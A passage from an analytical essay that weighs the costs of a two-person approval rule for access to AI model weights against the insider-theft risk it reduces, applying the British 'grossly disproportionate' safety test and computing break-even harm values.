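where r is the average review time and u is the fraction of the approver's time that reviews take up. With 10-minute reviews, the wait is 30 minutes if approvers are busy 75% of the time, 10 minutes if they are busy 50% of the time, and 90 minutes if they are busy 90% of the time. Going from 75% to 50% would take another 2,222 hours of approvers' time, costing about $440,000, and would save requesters about $1.3 million. It would be worth doing even if the approvers did nothing else between requests. It might also improve the reviews, since approvers with a long queue have a reason to rush.

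Lockouts are rarer but can be expensive. Suppose that three times a year, an outage lasts an hour longer because engineers can't reach a second person, and each extra hour costs the developer $500,000. That adds $1.5 million a year, more than half the cost of the routine requests. The developer can avoid most of this cost by letting one person alone restart servers or shut down a model.

Goodwill is much harder to price. A researcher who has to justify a routine experiment several times a day may feel that the company distrusts her. She may keep an unofficial copy of the weights to get around the rule, or she may leave. If the rule drove away one extra researcher a year and replacing her cost $1 million, the rule's total cost would rise by more than a third. Alexander described a related problem at Aspen. He wanted tighter controls, but said the NSA had to balance them with giving people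 the information they needed for their jobs.

The $2.7 million doesn't count lockouts, lost goodwill, or the cost of building the approval system, which might be large in the first year.

### How much risk remains

Squaring the probability that an insider tries to steal the weights overstates the benefit of a two-person rule. If that probability is 1% each year, squaring it gives a remaining risk of 0.01%, which assumes that a theft can succeed only if two people independently decide to steal in the same year. But one thief may find a way around the rule, recruit a partner, or get a bad request past an honest approver.

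A better estimate of the remaining yearly risk is

p × [b + (1 − b)(s + (1 − s)m)],

where

- p is the chance that an insider attempts a theft that would succeed without the rule,
- b is the share of attempts that use a bypass,
- s is the share of the other attempts in which the thief has a willing accomplice who can act as the second person, and
- m is the chance that an honest second person misses the theft.

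Suppose p is 1%, b is 0.3, s is 0.1 and m is 0.2, and consider 1,000 attempts. In 300 of them, the thief uses a bypass and succeeds. In 70 of the other 700, the thief has an accomplice and succeeds. In the remaining 630, the second person is honest but misses the theft 126 times. Altogether 496 attempts succeed, so the rule reduces the yearly risk from 1% to about 0.50%. That is about fifty times the 0.01% we would get by squaring p.

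If the developer closes most of the bypasses and b falls to 0.05, the remaining risk is about 0.32%. Perfect approvers who never missed a theft and never colluded would achieve about the same if b stayed at 0.3, because the bypasses alone would leave a risk of 0.30%. The share of attempts that the rule stops can also be written as

(1 − b)(1 − s)(1 − m),

which is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 50%, in the main example. Halving b raises it to 61%, halving m raises it to 57%, and halving s raises it only to 53%. With these inputs, finding forgotten copies of the weights would do more good than an equally successful effort to make approvers more careful.

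None of the inputs was measured at an AI company. The collusion rates for spies and fraudsters aren't good substitutes, nor are the miss rates in hospitals. The value used for m also has to cover the whole theft, which may take many approvals.

The rule can also change p, because some insiders would give up if they expected a second person to catch them. These would mostly be insiders without a bypass or an accomplice. Suppose half of the 630 thieves facing an honest approver gave up. The approver would then miss 63 of the other 315, and 433 of the original 1,000 attempts would succeed instead of 496. Deterrence would reduce the remaining risk only from 0.50% to 0.43%.

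The rule reduces risk less if the developer gives more people access to the weights so that there are enough approvers. If this doubled p to 2%, the remaining risk would be 0.99%, and the rule would have achieved almost nothing. The developer can avoid this by not giving approvers any new access.

### Gross disproportion

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the developer adopts the rule if the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. British safety law gives more weight to precautions. An employer must take any "reasonably practicable" precaution, which regulators have for decades interpreted as any practicable precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

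The wording comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could omit the precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

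HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, says the presumption is in favor of the precaution. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) The guide gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Most real decisions fall between these extremes.

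HSE divides a precaution's cost by its benefit and compares the result with a number it calls the *disproportion factor*. If the factor is 3, an employer must take a precaution that costs up to three times as much as the harm it prevents. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor, and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider. Its nuclear specialists start from figures that HSE submitted to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public.

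HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will operate for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Using 2003 values for deaths and injuries, HSE calculates the expected harm over the plant's life as £9,283. HSE considers it unlikely that a company would have to spend more than 10 times the expected harm, so this company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

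The test's legal basis is disputed. The safety trade article *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* (SHP) points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing the test with one based on what is proportionate. Nail's law firm, which had proposed substantially the same change, welcomed the recommendation.

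The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. The government planned to consult by the summer and finish before the end of the year. *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, warned that treating caution as inefficiency could change the baseline regulators use to judge what is proportionate. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. Some of the work on defining risk was more than 90 days late.

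The test concerns health and safety at work, so applying it to model weights is an analogy. The best reason for the analogy is that much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people outside the company, who have no say in how it protects the weights. A company that weighed only its own losses would spend too little. The main argument against a high factor is that money is limited. A developer that spends $10 to prevent $1 of harm with one precaution may be neglecting another that would prevent $5 for the same money.

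HSE also expects employers to follow established good practice without first doing a cost-benefit analysis. They can't use such an analysis to avoid good practice unless they show that their alternative is at least as effective. If two-person approval were established good practice for model weights, the calculation below would be largely unnecessary. RAND's report recommends two-person approval and Anthropic reports using it. But HSE warns its staff that a high standard doesn't become a requirement just because a few employers have adopted it, and by that reasoning the calculation is still needed.

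### The break-even harm

The rule passes the test if its yearly cost is no more than the disproportion factor times the expected harm it prevents each year. If C is the cost and F is the factor, the average harm from a theft therefore has to be at least

C / [F × p(1 − b)(1 − s)(1 − m)].

In the main example, the rule costs $2.7 million and lowers the yearly risk by 0.504 percentage points. It breaks even if the loss it guards against is about $530 million at a factor of 1, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, or about $53 million at a factor of 10.

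This harm is an average over all successful thefts. Most might do little damage, perhaps because the thief never manages to use the model. But if one theft in 100 caused a $53 billion disaster, that alone would bring the average to $530 million. The deaths and injuries in HSE's hypothetical explosion add up to about £37 million in 2003 values. Inflation and exchange rates make the comparison rough, but at a factor of 10, the break-even harm is of the same order as the harm from one serious industrial accident.

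The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as they were:

| Change to the main example | Break-even harm, factor of 1 | Break-even harm, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $530 million | $53 million |
| 5% of attempts use a bypass, not 30% | $390 million | $39 million |
| 70% of attempts use a bypass | $1.2 billion | $120 million |
| 30% of the other thieves have an accomplice, not 10% | $680 million | $68 million |
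| Honest approvers miss 60% of thefts, not 20% | $1.1 billion | $110 million |
| Chance of an attempt is 5% a year, not 1% | $110 million | $11 million |
| Chance of an attempt is 0.1% a year | $5.3 billion | $530 million |
| Waiting costs nothing | $130 million | $13 million |
| Each request wastes four hours of waiting, not 30 minutes | $3.3 billion | $330 million |

The chance of an attempt and the cost of waiting affect break-even the most. Combining the changes gives a much wider range of break-even values. At a factor of 1, break-even is about $20 million if the chance of an attempt is 5%, only 5% of attempts use a bypass, and waiting costs nothing. It rises to about $77 billion if the chance of an attempt is 0.1%, 70% of attempts use a bypass, and each request wastes four hours.

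HSE's checklist allows for this kind of uncertainty. It notes that some inputs can be off by a factor of three or more. If a precaution fails the test by less than that margin, and the employer hasn't already used the extreme value of the input, the result is not a compelling reason to reject the precaution. For example, if a developer thought a theft would do $30 million of harm and used a factor of 10, the two-person rule would narrowly fail the test in the main example. Under HSE's approach, the developer shouldn't drop the rule on that basis.

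### Objections to the estimate

The chance of an attempt is probably the hardest input to justify. As with the nuclear record, a few years without a known theft are weak evidence that the risk is low. With a 10% chance of a theft each year, a developer would still have a 59% chance of getting through five years without one (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

This uncertainty makes the calculation easy to manipulate. An executive who dislikes the rule can set p at 0.1%, and a security team that wants a bigger budget can set it at 5%. Neither figure is obviously unreasonable, yet the break-even harm differs by a factor of 50. An outside reviewer should therefore see the inputs as well as the result.

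A deeper problem is that HSE designed its method for accidents, whereas a thief will look for a way around an approver. The formula treats b, s and m as fixed, but they depend partly on the thief's choices. If the developer closes one bypass, some thieves will use another, so b may stay near 0.3 until the developer has closed nearly all of them. An insider who can choose when to submit a request will do it when the approvers are tired, so m in a real theft may be higher than the average in a test. Both effects mean the rule prevents less than the formula suggests.

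The formula covers only insiders, but a second approver may also stop outsiders with stolen accounts and catch honest mistakes. Under HSE's checklist, every benefit of a precaution counts, including reductions in other risks. Adding these benefits would lower the break-even harm, though someone would have to estimate them too.

Some people will also object to putting a price on a catastrophe. If a stolen model helped someone kill thousands of people, a dollar figure would leave out much of what mattered, and a small error in the estimated chance of such an event could outweigh everything else in the calculation. HSE's inspectors will not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole case for leaving out a precaution, or as a justification for an intolerable risk.

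Given these objections, $530 million is not a reliable threshold for any real company. But the method is more reliable for comparing two uses of the rule, because many of the uncertain inputs affect both. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 requests are for full copies of the weights, and that reviewing those 200 accounts for half of the thefts the rule prevents. Reviewing them costs about $27,000 a year, so at a factor of 1 it breaks even if a theft does about $11 million of harm. Reviewing the other 19,800 costs $2.6 million a year and breaks even if a theft does about $1.05 billion of harm.

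The case for a second approver on full copies is therefore strong even under much less favorable assumptions. If attempts were ten times rarer, those reviews would still break even at about $110 million. For routine experiments, the developer may do better with a less expensive process, such as having software check most requests and people audit a random sample, as long as it tightly limits how much data each experiment can output.
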